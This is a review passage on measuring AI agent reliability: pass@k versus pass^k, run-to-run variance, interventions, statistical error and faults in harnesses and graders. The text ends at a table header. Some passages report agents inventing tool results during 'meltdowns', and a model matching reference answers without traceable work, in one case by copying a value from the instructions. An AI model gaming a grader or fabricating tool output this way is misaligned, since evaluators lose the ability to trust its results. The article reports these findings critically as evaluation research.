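The researchers ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times on every case. Each model worked in Codex and in a simpler harness that let it query the records with SQL, a database language. The researchers measured aptitude as the share of cases an agent solved in at least one of three runs (pass@3), and unreliability as the share it solved in some runs but not all.

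| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, SQL harness | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average success rate, Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Unreliability, across the two harnesses | 32–36% | 7–8% |

Aptitude rose by only 2 to 7 points from Luna to Sol. Most of the gain in average success came from cases that Luna could already solve, but not every time. Luna solved about half the cases on all three runs, and Sol solved roughly four-fifths. Luna's total score in Codex also varied more between runs, at 62%, 69% and 76%, while Sol's stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. On a plot of average success against pass^3, Sol is above and to the right of Luna in both harnesses.

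This comparison covers one pair of models on one kind of task, and three runs can miss rare failures. But a change this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it appeared in both harnesses.

### Best runs and worst runs in conversation

The terms aptitude and unreliability come from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025), which studies language models in conversation rather than agents with tools. Aptitude is a model's performance in its best simulated conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its performance in the best and worst ones. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* explains that the original definitions use the 90th and 10th percentiles of many scores, but it uses the best and worst runs instead because it has only three.

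Laban tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding-style generation tasks, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The user gave the full instructions at once in some conversations and over several turns in others. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions were spread over several turns. Aptitude fell only slightly, and most of the loss came from a large increase in unreliability. Models that went wrong early in a conversation tended not to recover.

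The same model can therefore keep most of its ability but lose much of its reliability when conditions change. A user who looked only at the best conversations would hardly notice the difference.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* reports what it calls the opposite result. It tested Luna in the two multi-step harnesses and in a single call, where the model received selected evidence and answered at once. The multi-step harnesses raised aptitude by 10 to 11 points over the single call, while unreliability was similar, at 32% to 36% for the harnesses and 30% for the single call.

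The two findings are compatible, because "multi-turn" means something different in each. In Laban's conversations, the model has to start work before the user has fully specified the task, and it may commit to a wrong guess. The fault-finding agent has the whole task from the beginning and uses its extra steps to collect evidence, so more steps can help it even if they don't help in Laban's conversations.

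Separating aptitude from unreliability also shows why averages and reliability so often move together. If each case has three pass/fail runs, a case with mixed results scores either one-third or two-thirds of a point. The average success rate must therefore lie between A − 2U/3 and A − U/3, where A is aptitude and U is unreliability. If aptitude stays the same, an agent can raise its average only by becoming more reliable. So a plot of reliability against the average will tend to slope upwards, whereas a plot of reliability against aptitude could slope either way.

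### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting repeated failure as reliable. Outcome consistency does so and pass^k does not, but for two runs it is possible to convert one into the other. The chance of passing a task twice is p², which equals p − p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, with m for accuracy and C for outcome consistency, this gives

pass^2 = m − (1 − C)/4

When C comes from five runs, the subtracted term is too small on average, and multiplying it by 5/4 corrects this. If the dashboard's accuracy and consistency figures come from the same runs, the least accurate agent would pass a task twice in a row only about 10% of the time, despite an outcome consistency of 0.80. The rate would be about 36% for the agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, and about 75% for the most accurate agent. Ranking all 15 agents by this rate gives almost the same order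 as ranking them by accuracy. The main exception is the agent with 50.3% accuracy, which drops two places.

Reliability rises strongly with performance, even in the Princeton data, if only successes count as reliable, but the relationship is much weaker if reliability means whether failures are predictable.

The correlation between outcome consistency and accuracy also depends on the range of accuracies studied, because consistency is naturally lowest for agents that succeed about half the time. Among the nine dashboard agents with accuracies above 50%, consistency rises with accuracy (correlation 0.85). Among the six below 50%, it falls (correlation −0.80), though that figure depends heavily on the least accurate agent. A study of strong agents, such as the one on CORE-Bench, covers only the range where consistency rises. When a study also includes weak models, the two trends partly cancel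 out.

GAIA's three levels of difficulty produced a similar pattern. For most models, outcome consistency rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, although Rabanser and colleagues had thought it might be lowest on the medium tasks. The formula would predict both trends. Consistency falls when a strong model goes from nearly always passing to passing half the time, and it rises when a weak model goes from passing half the time to nearly always failing.

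In the fault-finding results, the stronger model, Sol, was much steadier than Luna, and neither the measure nor the ceiling fully explains this. On the Princeton team's measure of outcome consistency, a case with mixed results over three runs scores 1/9, so Luna would score about 0.70 overall and Sol about 0.93. Sol's higher accuracy alone guarantees a score of only about 0.5.

Differences between the tasks may explain the remaining gap. A fault-finding agent works on a fixed set of records without internet access, and each case has a definite cause, so better reasoning should lead to the same answer each time. GAIA involves open web searches, where even a strong model's runs can diverge at many points. τ-bench, where reliability improved moderately, falls between the two. But the studies also used different models and harnesses. Only GPT-5.2 appears in both the Princeton and the CORE-Bench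 comparisons, and neither of the fault-finding models appears in either, so no available comparison separates the effect of the task from that of the model.

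## Experiments on what makes agents unstable

To learn why an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, researchers have compared its successful and failed runs step by step, because comparing different models can't explain the difference. They have also changed one condition at a time, such as the wording of the instructions, to see whether the agent succeeds more consistently. Some of these experiments also show whether developers can make an agent more reliable without reducing the range of tasks it can solve.

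### Small differences at the start of a run

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. They paired each of three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with each of two harnesses, and tested each pair at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

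Each configuration's best and worst total scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but results on individual tasks varied much more. In nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal harness, Devstral-2 had a pass^5 of 49.1%, a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. In the other harness, R2E-Gym, the same model's pass@5 at temperature 0 was 24.9 points higher than its pass@1, the largest such difference in the study. The paper's introduction calls this the gap between the best and worst cases, but the gap from pass^5 to pass@5 can be wider, and was 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

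At temperature 1, the median pair of DeepSWE-preview runs in nano-agent first differed at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median was the 56th token, still within the first 1% of the run. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't make total scores steadier for any of the six combinations of model and harness, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run gave a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other gave a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, whose location the model had guessed, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

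The example shows how a trivial difference can grow into a failure. But runs diverge this early whether or not their results differ, so most early differences are probably harmless. Counting tokens doesn't show which ones matter.

### Do failed runs leave a usual path?

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for where failed runs go wrong. The data come from Toolathlon, a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using applications such as Google Calendar and Notion. DeepSeek-3.2-Thinking is another unstable high scorer on this test. It passed 35.2% of its runs, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5.1, but it passed all three runs on only 16.7% of tasks, compared with 22.2% for GPT-5.1.

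Lee concentrated on the 515 combinations of model and task with mixed results. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. Lee calls this list the canonical path, although it ignores the order of the tools. A run's adherence to the path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

where T is the set of tools the run used and C is the canonical list. Adherence is 1 if the two sets are identical, and both missing and extra tools lower it.

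On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The gap was close to zero for the first half of a run and widened mainly near the end. After calling a tool that was not on the list, an agent was also 22.7 percentage points more likely to choose another next. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually off the path instead of making one decisive early mistake, and calls this drift a "causal mechanism" of failure in the paper's subtitle.

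The design supports a weaker claim because Lee didn't make some runs follow the path and others leave it. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but something else may have caused both the drift and the failure. For example, an agent that misreads a file might then try unusual tools and also give a wrong answer. Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out an unobserved cause like this.

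Failure could also cause the drift. An agent that is stuck may try other tools, and one that gives up never makes the final calls. In Lee's example, a successful run fetched data, wrote a file and finished in six steps. The failed run switched to a different fetching tool at the sixth step, made 32 more calls to unlisted tools and stopped without writing the file. Not writing the file was part of the failure, and it also lowered the run's adherence. If this happens often, the gap would widen late in the run, as Lee found.

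The results also do not rule out decisive early mistakes, because Lee's measure records only the names of tools. The two Django runs both began by calling the same command-line tool and differed only in where they searched, so the measure would have shown no difference between them at that point.

Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This is a statistical prediction, as Lee did not restart any runs. A real monitor would also need an estimate of each run's total length to locate the three-quarter point. As a better test, Lee proposes copying a run when drift appears, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and letting the other continue.

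### Changing the conditions

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide stronger evidence about causes because they changed the conditions themselves. They ran agents three times on each OSWorld desktop task under each condition. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result before and after a change.

| Change | Model | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
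| | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |
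| Plans based on earlier runs | GPT-5 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% |

For the temperature test, the researchers also stopped the server's workload from affecting the model's arithmetic. Repeated success rose for two models and fell for the third. For certain tasks, all three still succeeded on some runs and failed on others, presumably because the desktop itself behaved slightly differently from run to run. Deliberate cosmetic changes to the desktop significantly reduced Claude's repeated success but not that of the other two models.

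Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote each task to spell out what the grading program would check. The number of tasks that the agent passed on all three runs rose by 48 with GPT-5, though the increase with Kimi was too small to be statistically significant. Some of the original instability therefore came from instructions with several reasonable interpretations, only one of which the grader accepted. An ordinary user could also write clearer instructions, but wouldn't have a grading program to consult.

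In the last experiment, the researchers kept the clearer instructions and added a plan based on the agent's earlier runs, then revised the plan once. The software that wrote the plans knew which runs had passed. GPT-5 improved on both measures, while Claude got worse after the first plan and recovered most of the loss after the revision. The researchers suspect that the plans missed important steps because Claude often works through code whose effects don't appear on the screen.

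With plans, Kimi's pass^3 rose by 4.2 points, but its average rose by only 0.8. If no task had got worse, the average would have risen by at least 1.4 points, because each task that newly succeeds in all three runs adds at least one success. The plans therefore made Kimi more consistent on some tasks but worse on others.

### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail, and errors may become more frequent as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. However, accuracy may have fallen because the later steps were harder.

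In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 programming, web-research and document-processing tasks. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

The paper defines a reliability decay curve as pass^k plotted against task length, but the curves it presents use pass@1, which fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. This shows that average performance declines with length, but not how much less repeatable the results become.

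Khanal and colleagues also argue that as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. For Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of runs on short tasks, they predict a rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, on tasks about four times as long. The actual rate was 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better on those longer tasks than the same calculation would predict. DeepSeek V3, for example, passed 84.8% of its runs, compared with a predicted 74.5%.

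The effect of task length depended on the type of work. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average programming score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document-processing score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Human working time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length.

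Another of their measures, the variance amplification factor, divides the variance of success rates across the longer tasks by the variance across the shorter ones. Like the gap between METR's time horizons, it reflects differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs. High values for the strongest models therefore don't necessarily mean that those models become more erratic on long tasks.

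The factor also follows almost entirely from the average pass rates, because the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones. Those averages give a variance ratio of 2.4, close to the reported 2.60. For Qwen3 32B, the calculated and reported values are both 1.26. A high factor mainly shows that a model did nearly perfectly on short tasks and somewhat less well on long ones, although Khanal and colleagues interpret it as a sign of capability.

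They use "meltdown" to mean a change from coherent work to behaviour such as looping or inventing tool results. To detect it, they calculate the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of those calls that used tool i. A meltdown begins when H first exceeds a set threshold after rising sharply over the previous five steps. The researchers chose the thresholds to match pilot runs that people had labelled by hand.

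The strongest models had the most meltdowns by this measure, in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the models' more ambitious strategies, but high entropy can come from either ambition or confusion. Calling five different tools in a row gives the highest possible value, about 1.61, even if each call was sensible. Repeating one call indefinitely gives 0, so the measure would miss a collapse like those in Vending-Bench if the agent kept using the same tool.

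One of the two harnesses gave the agent a notepad whose contents reappeared at every step. On long tasks, this extra memory didn't improve the partial-credit score of any of the ten models.

### Can reliability rise without a loss of reach?

Reliability and reach, as measured by pass^k and pass@k, trade off if raising one lowers the other. With exactly two runs per task, the connection is simple:

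pass@1 = (pass^2 + pass@2) / 2

If the average stays the same, reach falls by one point for every point gained in repeated success. An intervention can avoid this trade-off only by raising the average.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, studied failed runs and wrote rules, which they call runtime policies, for the harness to apply when an agent reached a similar situation. They then tested these policies. Most insert a short instruction, and a few block an action. In one task, the agent has to leave a server running. Without a policy, it starts the server, checks that it works and finishes, but the server shuts down when the agent's session ends. The policy inserts an instruction to restart the server independently of the session and check it again.

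The researchers ran three versions of GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with and without policies.

Their results also show how much of each agent's error came from variation between runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the expected squared shortfall from a perfect score on one task has two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part arises because the agent's average score on the task is below 1, and the second is the variance between runs. Averaged over tasks, the variance equals pass@1 − pass^2, so its share of the total error is (pass@1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass@1). This share is 0 for the predictable agent described earlier and 80% for the erratic one.

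| | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass@2 | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 59.8% → 63.2% | 50.6% → 54.0% | 69.0% → 72.4% | 23% → 25% |
| Terra | 64.4% → 70.7% | 55.2% → 60.9% | 73.6% → 80.5% | 26% → 33% |
| Sol | 75.3% → 80.5% | 64.4% → 73.6% | 86.2% → 87.4% | 44% → 35% |

The policies made Sol, the strongest model, more reliable but barely increased the number of tasks it could solve. The number of tasks it passed twice rose from 56 to 64, while the number it passed at least once rose only from 75 to 76. Luna and Terra improved on both measures but gave mixed results on about as many tasks as before, so the policies mainly increased the number of tasks they could solve.

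Sol's reach stayed nearly constant, but some of the tasks it passed changed. It passed four tasks at least once that it had previously failed twice, and it failed twice on three tasks that had previously given mixed results. With only two runs per task, some of these changes are probably due to chance. The rise in Sol's average was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers ran the two conditions on different dates.

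A randomised experiment with Terra gives better evidence that the policies themselves help. On the 14 tasks that the policies covered, the agent passed 17 of 28 runs with them, and between 10 and 12 of 28 in each of four other conditions. One of these interrupted the agent at the same moments but gave only general advice to review its work. The agent's pass rate was 25 percentage points higher with the policies than with this general advice, though with a wide margin of error (p = 0.061). The agent apparently needed to know what to fix, not just to be interrupted.

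The policies came from failures on the same set of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work on new ones. Agarwal and Jain also founded the company that makes the software for applying the policies. Sol's broad policies intervened on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the total cost by 47.7%, while Terra's narrower policies intervened on 15 and added only 0.9%.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated methods that repeatedly revise an agent's harness while leaving its model, GPT-5.4, unchanged. Each method was applied to two harnesses and two sets of tasks, one based on banking and the other on Terminal-Bench 2, for a total of 16 combinations. The original and final agents then ran eight times on every task. The paper defines "reliability" as the average success rate over those runs, or pass@1, and "coverage" as pass@8, the share of tasks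 solved at least once in eight runs. Neither measures repeated success directly, but if the average rises while coverage falls, the agent must be solving a smaller set of tasks more often.

Both measures rose in eight lines and fell in three, and in one line only the average rose. They moved in opposite directions in the other four:

| Method, harness and tasks | Change in average | Change in coverage |
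|---|---|---|
| A-Evolve, MiniSWE, banking | −1.2 points | +1 task |
| A-Evolve, Codex, banking | −2.2 points | +1 task |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE, Terminal-Bench | +1.8 points | −1 task |
| HyperAgents, Codex, Terminal-Bench | +2.7 points | −3 tasks |

The last line comes closest to showing a trade-off between solving more tasks and solving them reliably. The average score rose from 69.9% to 72.6%, but coverage, the number of tasks solved at least once, fell from 80 to 77. Even this is weak evidence, because the scores varied enough between the eight attempts that chance could explain any of the four changes in the average. Three of the four changes in coverage involved a single task.

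All 16 final agents solved some tasks that the original had never solved and failed on others that it had. In one banking line, the average rose by 5.2 points even though the agent no longer solved ten tasks it had solved before. Chance explains part of this turnover. An agent that solves a task on 10% of runs has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight runs, so the task can easily appear to be gained or lost when nothing has changed. But some changes had identifiable causes. When Wang and colleagues inspected runs on tasks with large changes, they found that successful agents preserved files they would need later, while unsuccessful ones stopped too soon or produced work that ran only in their own session.

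These results suggest that developers can often improve an agent's average without losing reach overall, but usually at a higher cost. Eight of the 11 lines with a higher average also cost more per run.

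## Statistical studies of how far a plotted point can be trusted

A point on a reliability-performance plot is an estimate from a limited number of runs and tasks, so repeating the test would move it. It can move far enough to change which configurations are on the Pareto frontier.

### What a few runs can establish

An agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten has a measured success rate of 100%, but its true rate may be much lower. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of ten successes is p^10. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

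p^10 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.741

An agent with a true success rate below 74% would succeed in ten out of ten runs less than one time in 20. A perfect record over ten runs is therefore still compatible with an agent that fails a quarter of the time. For n successes in n runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n. To show at this confidence level that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator needs 29 runs without a failure, and to show 99% takes 299.

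The standard error of a success rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is usually calculated as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. An evaluator who replaces p with a measured rate of 100% gets a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't prove the true rate is 100%.

A similar calculation works for the median. Suppose an agent makes five runs and gets five different scores. Each run has a one-half chance of scoring below the agent's true median. The interval from the lowest score to the highest misses the true median only if all five runs fall above it or all five fall below it, which has probability

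2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16 = 6.25%

The interval therefore covers the true median with probability 93.75%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Tied scores can only raise this figure. With three runs, the probability is 75%.

With ten runs, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest score covers the true median with probability 97.9%. For the three invented agents A, B and C, the intervals are 0 to 91, 75 to 79, and 0 to 100. A's measured median was 88.5, but A failed four of its ten runs and could easily have a true failure rate above one half, in which case its true median would be the score of a failed run.

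Pass^k is harder to estimate than a success rate. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimator for one task:

Var = Σ w_r (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

w_r = C(k,r) × C(n−k,k−r) / C(n,k)

The weight w_r is the probability that two random selections of k runs share exactly r runs. If p is 0.8 and the agent makes ten runs, the standard error is 13 percentage points for the success rate and 29 points for pass^5, whose true value is 33%. The error for pass^5 is so large because overlapping selections are not independent evidence. Averaging over many tasks reduces both errors.

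### Runs, tasks and scenarios

Milletarì and Kundu divide a test into three levels. A scenario is a setting with its own tools and starting data, such as a shop or a bank. Each scenario contains several tasks, and the agent makes several runs at each task. For one scenario with M tasks and n runs per task, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(nM)

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance between runs of the same task.

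The second term comes from random variation between runs of the same task. The measured rate on one task has variance p(1 − p)/n, and averaging over M independent tasks divides this by M. The first term comes from the choice of tasks, since another selection might have been easier or harder. It doesn't contain n, so extra runs cannot reduce it.

The same reasoning applies one level up. With S scenarios of M tasks each, and a variance of ω² between the scenarios' true averages, the total is

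Var = ω²/S + τ²/(SM) + E[p(1 − p)]/(SMn)

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the two lower levels with a simulation of 20 tasks. They drew each task's success probability uniformly from between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs per task. The average success rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Variation between runs alone would have contributed 2.0 points. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

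For tasks like these, the formula gives an expected standard error of 11.2 points with one run per task, 6.8 with 20 runs and 6.5 with 100. Going from 20 runs to 100 takes five times as much computation but reduces the error by only 0.3 points. Spreading the original 400 runs over 40 tasks would reduce the error to 5.0 points.

These figures apply to predicting performance on new tasks of the same kind. If only the tasks in the test matter, the choice of tasks adds no error, and enough runs will make the estimate as precise as needed. The prediction also assumes that the test's tasks are a random sample of such tasks, and more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection.

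Variation between scenarios can add a great deal of uncertainty to a score. Milletarì and Kundu analysed a Qwen model's results on Thinkingbox, where its average success rate ranged from 45.7% at one of the test's five invented companies to 64.0% at another. Their figures imply that the overall average has a standard error of about 1.5 points if only those five companies are of interest, and about 3.3 points if they are treated as a sample of businesses in general.

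Error bars on two separate points can also make a real difference look doubtful. Two configurations tested on the same tasks tend to do worse on the same ones, and this shared variation cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. On the hotel tasks, the Qwen model passed 53.4% of its runs before additional training and 62.7% afterwards. The standard errors were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the 95% intervals overlap, but the standard error of the 9.3-point gain was only 1.1. Across all five companies, the training clearly raised the average but made no significant difference to pass@5 or pass@20.

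*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a 2026 workshop paper by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, argues that evaluators should treat agent tests as experiments and plan the number of tasks and runs accordingly. If the total number of runs is fixed, variation between runs adds the same amount to the variance of the average however the runs are divided among tasks, so the average is most precise when the test has as many tasks as possible. In the paper's example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

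This advice works for the performance axis but not for the reliability axis, which needs repeated runs of each task. The evaluator should first decide how many runs of each task the reliability measure needs, then use the rest of the budget to add tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models 64 times per question on GAIA and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They summarise consistency with the intraclass correlation, which for pass/fail runs is

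ICC = τ² / (τ² + E[p(1 − p)])

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. One study recommends trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o passed 6.6% of its runs with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 passed 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The study concludes that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable.

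However, their published figures imply that the variance between runs of the same question was about twice as high for GPT-5 (0.094) as for GPT-4o (0.043). GPT-4o's results were more consistent because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because its pass rate varied so little between questions. An agent that passed every task with probability 0.99 would have an ICC of 0, the same as the erratic agent. The ICC is useful for judging how well a single run separates easy tasks from hard ones, but it is a poor choice for a reliability axis.

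The paper also gives the pooled error formula that Milletarì and Kundu warn against, although its published intervals evidently do not use it. GPT-4o's average of 22.7% on 53 of the easier GAIA questions has an interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. The pooled formula would have given a margin of only 1.4 points either way.

### How often results change on repetition

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five configurations five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test based on long pieces of professional work. Scripts grade the results, which fall into pass, partial and fail bands. A task counted as unstable if its runs fell into more than one band.

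| Model | Unstable tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 9.8–30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 12.8–35.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | 14.3–37.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17.5–41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 33.0–59.6% |

The intervals for the top four models overlap so much that their order means little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks clearly worse, but when the researchers tested it in a separate campaign with the same configuration, only 22 of 87 tasks (25.3%) were unstable. They had drawn the 50 tasks at random from those 87, after grouping them by difficulty and original result, so they should have found about 13 unstable tasks rather than the 23 they did find.

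Sediqin and colleagues publish both results and conclude that a stability rating from five runs is only a sample. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide, so the conditions may have changed between the campaigns, although the study doesn't identify a change. The first campaign's result would have put Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the middle of the table.

The grading scripts don't explain the instability. When the researchers graded the same output five times, they got the same verdict every time on all 108 tasks in the wider study. They also excluded runs that failed because of the testing equipment, identifying them by signs such as exhausted credit or a lack of tool calls. This rule may exclude some real failures, because an agent that gives up at once makes no tool calls either.

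A stable result can still contradict the published score. Gemini 3.6 Flash originally scored full marks on one task, then zero on all five repeats. The task counts as stable because the repeats agree with each other. Of the 181 stable results in the table, 16 fell in a different band from the original run.

Stability also does not show that an agent passed by doing the required work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest unstable tasks, but in 10 of the 21 passing runs the researchers checked, its answer matched the reference without any computation they could trace. In one of those 10 runs, it had copied from the instructions a value it was supposed to calculate.

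Instability was also common on a second test. Sediqin and colleagues examined public results for five configurations on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Of 180 passes, 68 were on tasks that the same configuration failed in other runs. These included 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1.

### Why the best observed point is usually too good

Choosing the configuration with the best score favors lucky ones, so that score tends to overestimate how well the configuration performs. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten agents all succeed on 80% of runs, and each makes ten runs. The chance that a given agent has a perfect record is 0.8^10, or 10.7%, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (1 − 0.107)^10, or 68%. That agent would appear to be the most reliable, although it is no better than the others. On a reliability-performance plot, luck can affect both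 axes, because an agent that happens to avoid a few failures gains on both.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much public rankings overstate first-place scores. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. They put the expected overestimate at 0.9 points, which gives an adjusted score of 78.3%. The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 tests, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

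Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing repeated samples from its existing data. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, and ranked all the entries on that sample. They did this 5,000 times. For each sample, they measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They averaged this excess and scaled it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks.

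They used fewer than 500 tasks because an ordinary bootstrap copies the chance differences in the original scores and so favours the original leader too often. In a smaller sample, the noise from resampling outweighs those differences. But the rankings then reflect a noisier test than the actual one, which may make small but real differences look less certain.

The top three entries finished first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the samples. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test could not determine. To check the correction, they used half of each test's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

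The same approach gives the probability that a configuration belongs to the Pareto frontier:

1. Draw a sample of tasks with replacement, keeping each configuration's results on a task together.
2. Recalculate both coordinates of every configuration from the sample.
3. Find the frontier and record which configurations are on it.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of samples in which a configuration is on the frontier estimates the probability.

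Each task in the sample should keep all its runs, because the runs already reflect random variation within each task and drawing them again would count that variation twice. An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the test should instead keep the tasks fixed and draw new samples of runs within each one.

Agents A, B and C each have ten runs on one task, so an evaluator would draw samples from those runs. With a success threshold of 70 marks, C is on the frontier in about 97% of samples, B in 89% and A in 10%. B drops off the frontier when C or A has no failures in a sample, because B then has the lower median and its success rate is no higher.

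Resampling cannot produce a kind of result that never occurred in the original runs. B had no failures in its ten runs, so none of its resamples contains one, although its true success rate could be as low as 74%. The 89% is therefore probably too high. With so few runs, an evaluator should also report the lower bound on the success rate.

### Faults in the harness, provider and grader

Collecting more data reduces chance error but doesn't correct a fault in the test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post from Epoch AI, which runs AI tests independently, describes the many parts of a test that can affect a score. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. This is a reason to plot a separate point for each harness rather than call the agent unstable.

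The provider, the company whose computers run the model, is easier to overlook. Several companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI tested some of these services on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found faults unrelated to the model's ability. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or unfinished replies, or cut answers off at a shorter length than advertised. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers after up to three retries. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at some providers and below 40% at others, according to a chart from the study that appears in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

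Provider faults can affect either axis. A rate limit that blocks requests at busy times will make a steady agent look erratic. A length limit will cut off the same long answers on every run, which makes the agent look less capable but no less consistent. In another of Epoch AI's examples, an intermediary failed to pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so three configurations that should have differed performed the same.

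Some apparent effects of the test set-up are only noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one of OpenAI's open models, its average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the standard error of a single score near 77% is about three points.

Zhang and colleagues show how a fault in the harness and a fault in the grader can hide each other. They tested seven models on a ComtradeBench task that involves removing duplicate records, with five runs in the original harness and five in the revised one, which leaves removing the duplicates to the model. They graded every run twice, once with the original grader and once by comparing the records with the correct ones. The table gives average scores for three of the models.

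| | Original harness, original grader | Original harness, correct records | Revised harness, original grader | Revised harness, correct records |
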